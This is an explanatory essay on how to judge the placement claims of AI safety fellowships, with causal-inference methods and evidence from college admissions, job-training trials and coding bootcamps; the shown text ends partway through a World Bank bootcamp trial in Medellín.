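# What bootcamps, accelerators, research internships and fellowships in other fields teach AI safety fellowships

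## What do AI safety fellowships claim, and what is missing from the claims?

AI safety fellowships are selective programmes that help people start work on AI safety, the research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They last weeks or months and provide mentorship and usually a stipend. Fellows typically join a project under an experienced researcher, produce a paper or report, and then look for a job, a grant or another programme. The oldest fellowship seems to be AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018. Organisations that run fellowships justify them to donors and applicants mostly by citing the share of past participants who now work in the field.

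The best-funded example is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month for twelve weeks, covers housing, meals and travel, and adds a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical work. More than 80% of those who apply for a further six to twelve months of funding get it. MATS had room for 120 fellows, according to its *Summer 2026* announcement, and about 2,200 people applied, or 18 for every place, according to an unsigned analysis of the selection data, apparently by MATS (2026) itself.

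Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a fellowship. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Training Programs*, a machine-written guide whose figures may be out of date, lists the stipend as $2,100 a week and the full-time hiring rate as above 40%. ML4Good's free residential bootcamps are among the shorter programmes, lasting eight days, and are closer to a crash course than a research post. About 130 to 150 people apply to a typical camp, the organisers interview about 40, and around 20 attend. Each camp costs roughly €30,000.

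### The published numbers

A placement rate is the share of a stated group of participants who hold a stated kind of job by a stated date. Few of the published figures come with all three details. When MATS recruited for summer 2026, it wrote that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but it did not say which years' graduates the figure covered. Its current figure is 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The two figures may cover different groups of alumni, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anything got worse. MATS doesn't say how many people the 75% is based on or how it found out where they work.

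Response rates matter as much as denominators. MATS surveyed everyone from its first four programmes for its 2024 alumni analysis, and 72 people answered, 46% of the total, which implies about 157 alumni. Longterm Wiki repeats a figure of 78% for the share of MATS alumni in alignment work, which would be 56 of the 72 respondents. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the roughly 85 alumni who didn't answer worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

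A later survey suggests that the error makes outcomes look better than they are. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered a questionnaire from MATS. If it went to all of the roughly 446 people who had by then been through the programme, little more than a quarter replied. The results by cohort cover 106 of the respondents and list about 95% of them as working at an AI safety organisation, some twenty points above the rate that MATS reports for its alumni at large. Alumni who are doing well are probably keener to reply, as the unnamed analyst warns. Loose coding may also inflate the figure. In one cohort of 18 respondents, 94% are counted as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models, so the categories must overlap heavily. The analyst's summary gives a different range for the share at safety organisations,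 "50–80%+". I would not rely much on any of these percentages.

 Their use is in showing how far a figure can move with the choice of who answers.

### The audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, reviewed the public claims of 17 AI safety programmes, including MATS, Anthropic Fellows, AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs and the Horizon Fellowship. She used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each against the live page. By her count, donors have given at least $70 million to programmes of this kind. She scored the 17 programmes on five points.

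| What a programme could publish | Programmes that do, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A fully loaded cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

The first row matters most. All 17 programmes reject most of their applicants, and Thomas-Walters notes that they score those applicants and keep their contact details. But no programme has published what happened to the people it rejected. Programmes that discuss what their alumni would have done otherwise have only asked the alumni.

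She also found that the richer organisations tended to give less detail. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses and has raised $35 million, advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs publishes its 90% figure only in recruitment posts. Talos, a policy fellowship, gives a fraction, 58 of 83 alumni, but in an appeal for donations. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had little reason to. His explanation may well be right, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence.

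The audit prompted at least one programme outside the 17, ML4Good, to publish an impact assessment it had already written for a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome, and measures chosen before the alumni survey went out. It has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to add one for its next cohort.

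Some evaluations of these fellowships are not public. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and shared none of those investigations publicly; he expects that it did the same for its other large grantees. A member of its staff writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the grantmaker's surveys and many conversations with people now working on AI risk point to large effects. The conversations, at least, were with people who ended up in the field. Outsiders can't check whether any of the private evaluations followed rejected applicants.

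MATS already has half the data needed to compare the later publications of applicants who got in with those of applicants who did not. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* joined application data to a tracker with 584 entries on the later papers of fellows from five rounds of cohorts. MATS would still need to run the same search for applicants who did not get in.

### Splitting a gap in two

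Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people. Later, 80 of them work in AI safety, compared with 40% of the applicants it rejected. A donor would want to know how much of this difference of 40 percentage points the fellowship caused.

The answer turns on a number that nobody can observe directly: how many of these same 100 people would be working in AI safety if they had never done the fellowship. What would have happened to the same person without the programme is the *counterfactual*. Suppose that 70 of the 100 would have found such work anyway. The *treatment effect* is the difference between a participant's outcome and the counterfactual, here 80 − 70 = 10 points on average. The remaining 70 − 40 = 30 points are the *selection effect*, the part of the gap that comes from who applied and who got in:

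(80 − 40) = (80 − 70) + (70 − 40)

Suppose instead that only 45 of the fellows would have found such work anyway. The treatment effect is then 35 points and the selection effect 5. The fellowship would publish the same 80% in both cases, and a follow-up of the rejected applicants would show the same 40%. So a raw comparison with rejected applicants, which none of the 17 programmes has published, would not by itself separate the two effects.

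If each fellow costs $50,000, the fellowship spends $5 million and can report a cost of $62,500 per placement. Its cost per *additional* placement is $500,000 in the first case and about $143,000 in the second. Even an additional placement may not add a researcher to the field, because the fellow may take a post that an equally good person would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters found nothing that any of the programmes had published on that question.

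Kidd objects that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into the field sooner, not to get people hired who would otherwise never have been. This is a reasonable aim, and the same arithmetic can measure it if the comparison is made at stated times. Suppose that, without the invented fellowship, 70 of the 100 fellows would be in the field after eighteen months and 78 after three years. If 80 are in the field both times with the fellowship, its effect shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, but eight people started earlier. A placement rate with no date can't show that benefit either.

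Selection is also useful, because an employer with hundreds of applications may welcome another organisation's screening and treat admission as a sign of quality, regardless of what the fellow learned. In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Much of what they valued would help a person get hired without making them better at the work.

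### Why asking the alumni doesn't settle it

In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines people who had only a slight doubt that the paper would have happened anyway with people who were nearly sure it would not have. The question also covers only the publication, and someone who would not have written that paper might have written another one and got the same job.

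A more serious problem, which a perfect response rate would not fix, is that alumni don't know what would have happened without the fellowship. They know what they planned beforehand, but not which other offers they would have received or whether they would have applied again after a rejection. Many people do apply again. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants (roughly 26%) reported an earlier application. Small errors in alumni's guesses can also change the estimated effect a lot. If the 100 invented fellows guess that 50 of them would have succeeded without the fellowship, when the true number is 70, the estimated effect is 30 percentage points instead of 10.

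Testimony from founders deserves more weight, because they are in a fair position to know how their organisations came about. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research group, thinks that its research agenda would probably have come into existence anyway, but more than a year later. However, two founders don't represent several hundred alumni, and programmes naturally quote the alumni with the best stories.

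Two organisations have tried to subtract the people who would have entered the field anyway, and in both cases this removed most of the headline figure. For BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, staff looked up the careers of all 342 participants and sent out a survey. They counted 18 people working on AI safety at the start and 123 about two years later, a rise of 105, but 85 of those 105 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot believes most of the other 20 would not be working in it without the course. Those 20 are under 6% of participants, compared with the headline figure of 37%, although BlueDot argues that the course also helped many of the 85 enter the field sooner.

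*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, an outside assessment by Holton and Yagudin, reaches a similar figure. It estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. The camp commissioned the work, and Arb Research's directors are camp alumni, a conflict of interest that the assessment discloses. Holton and Yagudin also acknowledge that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so some who seem to have changed course might have done so without it. Both estimates depend on someone's judgment of other people's intentions, and neither organisation had a comparison group of similar people who missed out, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

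Kidd's account of the alternative to MATS shows why such a group would be informative. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, he wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with safety research experience. He thinks the right comparison is with junior researchers who raise their own funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. No safety fellowship has published data on how often that works.

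People in other fields have been asking the same question for longer. Coding bootcamps advertise placement rates, startup accelerators advertise the money their companies raise, and research fellowships point to alumni who became professors. Like AI safety fellowships, they choose a few people from many and then take credit for how those people do. The difference is that economists and sociologists have followed the rejected applicants of some of these programmes, in a few cases for many years and in larger numbers than a single cohort of 20 or 120 could supply. The size of an effect may not carry over to AI safety fellowships, since employers in AI safety are still creating many of the jobs that fellows hope to fill, while bootcamp graduates enter an existing labour market. But those studies can show how much of a high placement rate tends to remain after researchers account for who was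 admitted.

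## How can a programme's effect be told apart from its choice of people?

Economists write the split between treatment effect and selection effect in terms of *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the programme and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it. The outcome might be earnings at age 30, or simply 1 for someone who works in AI safety and 0 for someone who doesn't. D is 1 for participants and 0 for everyone else, Y is the outcome that actually happened, and E[Y | D=1] means the average of Y among people for whom D is 1. Then

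E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0])

The left-hand side is the raw gap between participants and non-participants. E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] is the average treatment effect on the participants. The difference in round brackets is the selection effect, which is how far apart the two groups would have been without the programme. The equation is always true because E[Y(0) | D=1] is subtracted once and added once. In the invented fellowship with an 80% placement rate, E[Y(0) | D=1] was the 70% who would have found safety work anyway.

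To estimate E[Y(0) | D=1], the average outcome participants would have had without the programme, researchers use the outcomes of other people. Some comparison groups are much more believable than others.

The notation also works only if one person's outcome doesn't depend on who else gets in. Suppose a fellowship chooses between two equally good applicants by tossing a coin, and the winner takes a job that the loser would otherwise have got. A comparison of the two shows an effect of 100 percentage points, yet the field has as many people as it would have had without the fellowship. Comparing individuals can't detect this displacement, however well the researcher chooses them.

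### Admission lotteries

In an admission lottery, a programme picks at random among applicants it judges good enough. Winners and losers then have the same Y(0) on average, so the selection effect is zero apart from chance, and the raw gap in their outcomes estimates the treatment effect. This assumes that the organisers stuck to the draw and that the follow-up reaches winners and losers equally well. But organisers may admit a favourite who lost the draw, and losers may ignore a survey from a programme that turned them down. With few applicants, chance alone can also produce a large gap.

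*Evaluation of the College Possible Program* reports a randomised trial of College Possible, a two-year programme that prepares high-school students in Minneapolis and St. Paul for college. Of the 238 students in the trial, the programme admitted 134 at random, 101 in a first draw and 33 from the waiting list the following autumn. The other 104 formed the control group. College enrolment records came from a national clearinghouse, so the results didn't depend on who answered a questionnaire.

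Not everyone who won a place took it up. In the first draw, 96 of the 101 winners attended at least one session, but only 14 of the 33 admitted later did. The evaluation compared everyone offered a place with everyone not offered one. It included the students who never came because those who did were probably keener, and the control group contains both keen and less keen students. Economists call the result an *intention-to-treat* estimate. It measures the effect of an offer, which is smaller than the effect of taking part if some people decline.

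In the simplest case, researchers estimate the effect of taking part by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in participation that the offer caused. If an offer raises some outcome by 8 points on average, and 80% of those who win the draw take part while none of those who lose do, the effect on those who take part is 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. This is a *local effect*, because it applies only to people whose participation depended on the draw. The calculation also assumes that an offer does nothing for people who turn it down, which is doubtful for a prestigious fellowship because they might mention the offer to an employer.

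In the College Possible trial, the offer of a place raised enrolment at four-year colleges in the first autumn by an estimated 15.1 percentage points, adjusting for students' backgrounds. The estimated effect of taking part was 16 to 17 points. But the offer raised enrolment at any college by only 1.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that it mainly led students to choose four-year colleges over two-year ones.

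| First autumn after high school | Offered a place | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year college | 45.2% | 34.4% |
| Two-year college | 18.8% | 29.5% |
| Not enrolled | 36.1% | 36.2% |

College Possible seems to have moved students from two-year to four-year colleges without getting more of them into college. For example, ten of the students offered a place in the programme went to Augsburg College, while none of the controls did. Whether the programme worked therefore depends on which outcome you think it was meant to improve and when you measure it. By spring, the estimated effect of an offer on four-year enrolment had fallen to 9.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect on any enrolment was −8.3 points, also not statistically significant.

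A safety fellowship could produce the same pattern by moving people from one safety organisation to a more prestigious one. It would then appear to have a large effect on jobs at leading laboratories and no effect on the number of people in the field.

College Possible also randomised only its last places, so the trial provides little evidence about the strongest applicants, who got in without a draw. And a lottery compares a programme with whatever the losers do instead. If rejected students find help elsewhere, the trial measures how much better College Possible is than that help. This would noticeably change the measured effect of safety fellowships, because many rejected applicants try again or join another programme. That comparison is arguably the right one for a donor deciding whether one more fellowship is worth funding, but it doesn't measure the effect of mentorship compared with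 no mentorship.

### Waiting lists

Many programmes would refuse to draw lots but do keep a waiting list. When someone declines an offer, the organisers admit a person from the list, and a researcher can compare people who came off the list with people who stayed on it. If the organisers take names in random order, this amounts to a lottery. If they choose whom to admit, the comparison works only if their reasons are unrelated to how well the applicants would have done without the programme. It fails when they pick the most promising people left, or when the best people on the list have already accepted something else. Even when the comparison works, it measures only the effect of admitting people on the margin.

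Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, applied this design to the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League universities plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). They linked admissions files from several colleges to income tax records. Because a college chooses whom to take from its waiting list, they needed some evidence that its choices were unrelated to talent. For example, a college might take an applicant because its orchestra was short of a particular instrument, or because an essay happened to reach a sympathetic reader.

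People apply to several of these colleges at once, which let Chetty and colleagues test whether a college took the most talented people from its waiting list. If it did, other Ivy-Plus colleges should also have favoured those people. The researchers found no such pattern in the other colleges' decisions or internal ratings. The test relies on admissions committees broadly agreeing about what predicts success, so it could miss a quality that one college notices, the others overlook and employers later reward.

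In the waiting-list comparison, applicants admitted from the list had only slightly higher average income ranks than those who were not, and the difference was not statistically significant. They were also not clearly more likely to reach the top quarter of earners. But according to Chetty and colleagues, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university raised the chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50%, nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. Their 2023 working paper had put the increase for the top 1% at 60%.

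These two answers are compatible. Few people reach the top 1%, so even a large proportional increase involves a small share of students, and moving from the 95th percentile to the 99th raises a person's rank by only four percentile points. Similarly, a fellowship's main benefit could be that it occasionally leads someone to found an organisation or open a new line of research, which would barely change its placement rate.

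The comparison with flagship universities also required an extra step, because applicants who weren't admitted from the waiting list went to many different colleges. Missing out hurt those with weaker alternatives more, and Chetty and colleagues used this pattern to predict the effect for someone whose alternative was an average flagship. The 50% figure therefore depends partly on their model, unlike the simpler gap between people who did and didn't get in from the list.

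### Scores near the cutoff

Programmes that score applications and admit everyone above a line make a *regression discontinuity* possible. The researcher plots later outcomes against application scores and looks for a jump at the cutoff. With S for the score and c for the cutoff, the estimate is

lim(s↓c) E[Y | S=s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S=s]

Here s is a value of the score, and the arrows mean that s approaches the cutoff c from above (s↓c) or from below (s↑c). The formula therefore compares the average outcome of applicants who barely got in with that of near-miss applicants, who scored just below the cutoff.

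The key assumption is that Y(0) changes smoothly across the cutoff. An applicant with 71 points may be slightly stronger than one with 69, but without the programme, average outcomes would not jump at the cutoff. The assumption fails if reviewers know the cutoff and push applicants they like over it, or if another funder uses the same score to make its own awards. Few applicants score right at the cutoff, so researchers also include people further away, and the estimate then depends on choosing the right curve to relate scores to outcomes.

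A jump in outcomes at the cutoff measures the programme's effect only for applicants near it. Those with much stronger applications might gain much less from a fellowship, because they had other offers, or much more, because a good mentor could do more with them.

College Possible is a rare case where this design can be compared with a lottery. Before the trial, an analysis of historical data around the programme's rating cutoff suggested that the programme raised four-year enrolment by about 20 percentage points. The trial found an increase of about 15 points, which *Evaluation of the College Possible Program* describes as reasonably close. The historical analysis did worse on enrolment at any college, where it also suggested an increase of roughly 20 points. The trial's largest estimate for students who took part was 7.2 points, with a standard error of 6.8. The plausible range is therefore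 about −6 to nearly 21 points, so the trial doesn't quite rule out the earlier figure, but it doesn't support it either.

### Applicants who look alike

Without a lottery or a usable cutoff, researchers often fall back on a matched comparison. They find non-participants who resemble the participants in every recorded characteristic, such as age, education and earlier earnings, and treat the remaining difference in outcomes as the programme's effect. This requires the recorded characteristics to capture everything that affects both who takes part and how they do later. When they don't, the missing characteristic is usually motivation. At best, the method measures the effect on participants who have a close match among the non-participants, and the most unusual participants may not have one.

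LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested such adjustments against a known answer. He used the National Supported Work Demonstration, a 1970s programme that gave disadvantaged Americans a job for 9 to 18 months and chose participants at random from qualified applicants. Comparison with the randomised control group showed that the programme raised later annual earnings by $851 for women on welfare and $886 for men, in 1982 dollars, though the men's figure is fairly imprecise (standard error $476). LaLonde then estimated the effect again, replacing the control group with comparison groups from national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have had to do.

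| How the effect is estimated | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised control group | $851 | $886 |
| Survey comparison, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$2,143 | −$8,067 |
| Survey comparison, difference in earnings growth | $3,097 | $425 |
| Survey comparison, adjusted for all recorded characteristics and earlier earnings | $2,097 | −$1,228 |

The survey group in the table consists of household heads in general, who earned far more than the trainees before the programme. An economist might well have rejected some of these estimates for that reason. But a closer match didn't solve the problem. One of LaLonde's comparison groups contained only women who were on welfare in 1975 and out of work when surveyed in 1976. They had earned nearly the same as the trainees before the programme, and the estimate based on them passed the standard checks, but it was still about $2,100 too high.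 By 1979 the real control group was earning an average of $3,819 a year, while this comparison group was earning only $1,602.

A likely explanation is that the controls had all applied for a job programme and the women in the survey had not, although the survey women were also several years older. This is a reason to doubt comparisons between fellows and machine-learning graduates who never applied. Rejected applicants also wanted to get in, so LaLonde's results are weaker evidence against comparing fellows with them. The two groups still differ in how the organisers judged them.

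Admissions committees see essays, interviews and references that researchers never see, and their decisions reflect some of that information. *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College* (Dale and Krueger, 2002) uses those decisions by comparing students who applied to similar colleges and received the same acceptances and rejections. For example, if the University of Pennsylvania and the less selective Penn State both accept the same two students, and one goes to each, researchers can compare their later earnings.

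Dale and Krueger's data covered people who entered 30 mostly very selective colleges in 1976 and were working full-time in 1995. After ordinary adjustments for factors such as test scores, family income and high-school rank, attending a college whose average SAT score was 100 points higher was associated with 7.6% higher earnings. Among the 6,335 students whom Dale and Krueger could match by applications and admissions, the estimate fell to −1.6%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The change of sample doesn't explain the drop, because the ordinary adjustments gave 8.2% for these same students.

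They also found that, among students whom at least one college had rejected, earnings were about 7% higher for every additional 100 points in the average SAT score of the colleges that rejected them, even with the college they attended held constant. A college can't have taught anything to the students it rejected, so applying there must have been a sign of ability or ambition they already had.

But the method works only if students choose among their offers for reasons unrelated to their unrecorded abilities. Dale and Krueger found some evidence against this, since students with higher SAT scores were more likely to pick the most selective college that admitted them. If students with more unrecorded ability do the same, the true effect is even lower than their estimate. The bias could also run the other way, for example if confident students take a scholarship at a less selective college.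 Among the 2,330 students matched on exactly the same colleges, the estimate was −10.6%, low enough to raise some doubt about whether those choices were random.

Their estimate also doesn't apply to everyone. About 62% of students with more than one offer chose the most selective college, so the comparison depends on the minority who didn't, some of whom may have known that another college suited them better. Students from poorer families did seem to gain from attending a more selective college. Attending a college with an average SAT score 200 points higher was associated with about 8% higher earnings for students in the bottom tenth of predicted family income, but almost no difference for those from families with average incomes.

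Dale and Krueger's results seem to conflict with the waiting-list study mostly because the two studies measured different outcomes. Dale and Krueger looked at average earnings, and their survey put everyone who earned more than $200,000 in a single category. When Chetty and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their own, much larger data, they again found very small effects on average earnings and large effects on reaching the top 1%. The two designs have different weaknesses but gave similar answers for the same outcomes, which makes both more credible.

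The equivalent for a safety fellowship would be to compare people who accepted an offer with people who declined one. Both groups passed the same screening, but those who declined may have had something better to do, in which case the comparison would understate the fellowship's usefulness.

### Before and after

The weakest design has no comparison group. Evaluators ask participants about their situation before the programme and now, and attribute the change to the programme. This gives the effect on all participants, which is what most donors want to know, only if nothing would have changed without the programme.

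That is rarely plausible for people who have just applied to something. The women in LaLonde's experiment had earned about $850 two years before the programme and under $400 in the year before it. They joined at a low point, so some recovery was likely anyway. From 1975 to 1979 the average earnings of the women who took part rose by $3,775, but the control group's rose by $2,942, so the participants' rise was more than four times the experimental effect. Applicants to safety fellowships have often already decided to change careers, and most of the BlueDot participants who later entered the field had said so when they applied. A before-and-after survey would therefore tend to overstate a fellowship's effect in the same way.

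College Possible's students usually gain three or four points on the ACT, a college entrance exam, between their first practice test and the real one, and in a trial of the programme they improved about as much as expected. But the control group averaged 18.35 on the real test, against 17.85 for students offered a place. *Evaluation of the College Possible Program* suggests that some of the control group found help elsewhere, or that another year of school had raised everyone's scores.

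## Do coding bootcamps deliver the jobs and salaries they advertise?

A coding bootcamp is a short, intensive course that teaches people enough programming to apply for junior software jobs. Most last three or four months, and many accept people who have never written code. American bootcamps typically cost more than $10,000. Bootcamps have reported placement rates of 60% to 100%, according to *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, a World Bank report by Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues. Regulators who checked some of the highest rates found much lower ones. Even an accurate rate would not show that a bootcamp helped its students, who might have found jobs anyway, and the few studies that compare students with similar people who did not attend have mixed results.

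### How a school arrives at its rate

Suppose 100 people start a bootcamp and 80 finish it. Six months later the school asks the 80 graduates what they are doing. Thirty have full-time programming jobs, six do freelance or contract programming, and four work for the school itself as teaching assistants. Ten have jobs that don't involve programming. Fifteen are still looking for work, five have stopped looking or gone back to university, and ten don't answer.

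| What the school counts | Out of whom | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time programming jobs | Everyone who started | 30/100 = 30% |
| Full-time programming jobs | Graduates | 30/80 = 38% |
| Any paid programming work, including the school's own assistants | Graduates | 40/80 = 50% |
| Any paid programming work | Graduates who answered | 40/70 = 57% |
| Any paid programming work | Graduates who answered and wanted a job | 40/65 = 62% |
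| Any job | Graduates who answered and wanted a job | 50/65 = 77% |
| Any job at any time in the first twelve months | Graduates who answered and wanted a job | 59/65 = 91% |

The last row assumes that nine of the fifteen people still looking find some job in the following six months. It also counts anyone who got a job and then lost it. All seven rates describe the same 100 people, and a school could advertise any of them as its "placement rate" without making up any jobs.

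Most of these choices can be defended to some extent. A student who leaves in the second week to look after a parent is little evidence of how good the teaching is. But a school that ignores dropouts can raise its job placement rate by losing its weakest students before they graduate. Leaving out dropouts can also hide successes. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (Chun, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studied LaunchCode, an American non-profit that teaches programming for free. People who left its full-time course early found jobs in science and technology much faster than similar people on its part-time course, perhaps because employers hired them before they could finish.

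Leaving out people who aren't looking for work makes sense if they have started a master's degree, but less sense if they gave up after a hundred rejections. DeVry, an American for-profit university, advertised that 90% of its graduates who were "actively seeking employment" found work in their field within six months. New York's Attorney General found the claim misleading and reached a settlement with DeVry, according to a summary by the law firm Constantine Cannon (2017).

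A school can also choose whose salaries to count. If the invented school averages only the salaries of the thirty full-time programmers, it can publish an impressive figure that covers fewer than a third of the people who enrolled.

None of the seven rates is a treatment effect, since some of the students would have found programming jobs without the bootcamp.

### Flatiron School and BloomTech

In 2017 New York's Attorney General reached a $375,000 settlement with Flatiron School, a Manhattan bootcamp, over its advertising and its lack of a licence. Its courses lasted 12 to 16 weeks and cost $12,000 to $15,000. Flatiron had claimed that 98.5% of its graduates found employment within 180 days and that their average salary was $74,447. Technical.ly reported that the 98.5% included apprentices, contract workers and self-employed freelancers, which Flatiron had not disclosed clearly. Slashdot's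 *Code Bootcamp Fined $375K Over Employment Claims and Licensing Issues*, quoting Ars Technica, reports that some of the freelancers had worked for less than twelve weeks. The average salary covered only graduates with full-time jobs, who were 58% of classroom graduates and 39% of online graduates.

Flatiron was more open than most of its competitors. As eLearningInside noted at the time, it was the first bootcamp to publish a credible report on its graduates' outcomes. A careful reader of that report could have worked out what the 98.5% included, but few applicants read that carefully. Publishing the definitions somewhere is therefore not enough if the headline figure appears without them, as it does for most of the 17 safety programmes that Thomas-Walters audited.

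BloomTech, which was called Lambda School until 2022, advertised higher job placement rates than it reported privately to investors. It taught web development, data science and similar subjects in courses of six to nine months. According to *Consent Order* (2024), which resulted from an investigation by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the school claimed between 2017 and 2019 that employers hired 86% of its students within six months. From 2019 it advertised rates of at least 71%. But its reports to investors, which used better methods, consistently put the rate closer to 50%. For people who graduated in 2020, the rate in the first half of 2021 was about 30%. Austen Allred, the chief executive, also tweeted that one cohort had a 100% placement rate, then acknowledged in a private message that the sample was one student.

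BloomTech and Allred settled without admitting or denying these findings. BloomTech paid a penalty of $64,235 and Allred paid $100,000. The CFPB had cut BloomTech's penalty by almost $5 million because the company could not afford more.

BloomTech's way of charging was supposed to prevent this. Most students paid nothing upfront. Instead, they signed an income-share agreement to pay 17% of their income for 24 months, up to a total of $30,000, once they had a relevant job that paid more than $50,000 a year. A graduate earning $60,000 would pay $850 a month, or $20,400 in all. BloomTech told applicants that it made money only when they did. But it often sold the agreements to investors soon after students signed them, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, and it earned far more from these sales than from graduates' payments on the agreements it kept. Internally, BloomTech acknowledged that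 it could profit by enrolling more students each month even if fewer than half of them got qualifying jobs.

Paying a training programme for results can keep it honest only if the payment depends on what happens to the students and the programme bears the loss when they don't find work. BloomTech passed much of that risk to investors and gave them more accurate placement figures, while showing applicants inflated ones.

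### The industry's attempt at a standard

In 2017 a group of bootcamps founded the Council on Integrity in Results Reporting (CIRR) to agree on common definitions. Member schools had to account for their graduates 180 days after the course, showing separately how many had full-time jobs in the field, how many had part-time or contract work, how many the school had hired itself, and how many it could not reach. Readers could use this breakdown to calculate the rate they cared about instead of relying on the headline rate.

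Membership was voluntary, however. A school that reported 60% under the standard had to compete with schools that advertised 90% under their own definitions, so reporting honestly probably lost it students. Most members eventually stopped publishing CIRR reports, and the standard never became the industry norm.

### What graduates report

In independent surveys, schools at least don't choose the definitions. The best-known surveys come from Course Report, a company that monitors the bootcamp industry. *Technology Apprenticeships and Labor Market Outcomes* (Jabbari, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) summarises its 2020 survey of more than 3,000 graduates from over 100 bootcamps. After the course, 79% were employed, and earnings had risen by 56%. But the average student was 31 years old with seven years of work experience, and 74% already had a bachelor's degree. Many such people would have moved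 to a better job within a year or two anyway. The survey also covered only graduates, and those with good news were probably more likely to respond.

*Who's coding?* (Miltner, Kadar-Satat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 193 people who had attended bootcamps in the UK, including some who had dropped out. The survey closed in August 2022. Of the respondents, 84% had completed their course. About 73% had looked for a job afterwards, and 73% of those had found one. Pay had gone up for 43%, stayed the same for 43% and gone down for 14%.

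The placement rate here also depends on the denominator. About 85 people found a job after looking for one, which is 73% of the 116 who looked but only 53% of the 159 who answered the question about looking. Neither figure is quite right, because many of those who didn't look had found a job before the course ended or were happy to keep the one they had.

The pay figures are less encouraging than Course Report's, with more than half of the British respondents reporting no increase. The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, because large gains for a minority can produce a large average gain, and the surveys covered different countries and years. Still, 85% of the British respondents thought the course had been worth their time, and 69% thought it had been worth the money.

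Outcomes also varied widely with people's circumstances. Only 69% of people who were caring for someone finished the course, compared with 91% of those who weren't. People over 40 were less likely than younger people to report a pay rise (27% against 50%), even though more of them had prior experience of the subject. More than 90% of job seekers in the two highest income bands found work, compared with 25% in the lowest, but some of this gap could be due to people reporting higher incomes because they had found jobs. When Miltner and colleagues instead grouped people by how comfortable their finances had been during the course, the share who found work varied much less, from 67% to 81%.

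A school could therefore raise its placement rate without improving its teaching, by admitting young people with savings and no children. But this survey can't show how much of the difference between schools comes from such admissions choices, because it had no comparison group and relied on volunteers recruited through bootcamps' alumni networks, social media and personal contacts.

### The trial in Medellín

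In 2016, the World Bank used a lottery to test a coding bootcamp in Medellín, Colombia. The school, World Tech Makers, taught web programming for twelve weeks to people aged 18 to 28, about two-thirds of them from the city's poorer neighbourhoods. Of 903 applicants, 417 met the basic requirements, and the organisers drew names at random for 120 places.

After the lottery, 140 people turned down an offer, which was more than the number of places on the course. Applicants had little time to decide whether they could commit to three months of intensive study, and some of the classrooms were far from their homes. The organisers replaced those who refused with people from a randomly ordered list. Mulas and colleagues compared 119 people who had taken a place with 160 who had not received one. The 140 who refused seem to be in neither group.

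Leaving out the refusers weakens the comparison because the control group still includes people who would have refused. The College Possible trial avoided this problem. Those who accepted may have been more motivated, or they may have had nothing better to do, so the estimate could be too high or too low. The refusers looked much like everyone else on recorded characteristics such as age, education and earlier work.

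About six months after the course, people who had taken it were only 0.5 percentage points more likely to have a job, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 11. Mulas and colleagues also found no significant effect on job satisfaction, benefits, starting a business, education or perseverance. Because they tested seven outcomes, they required a p-value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, to reduce the risk of mistaking a fluke for an effect.

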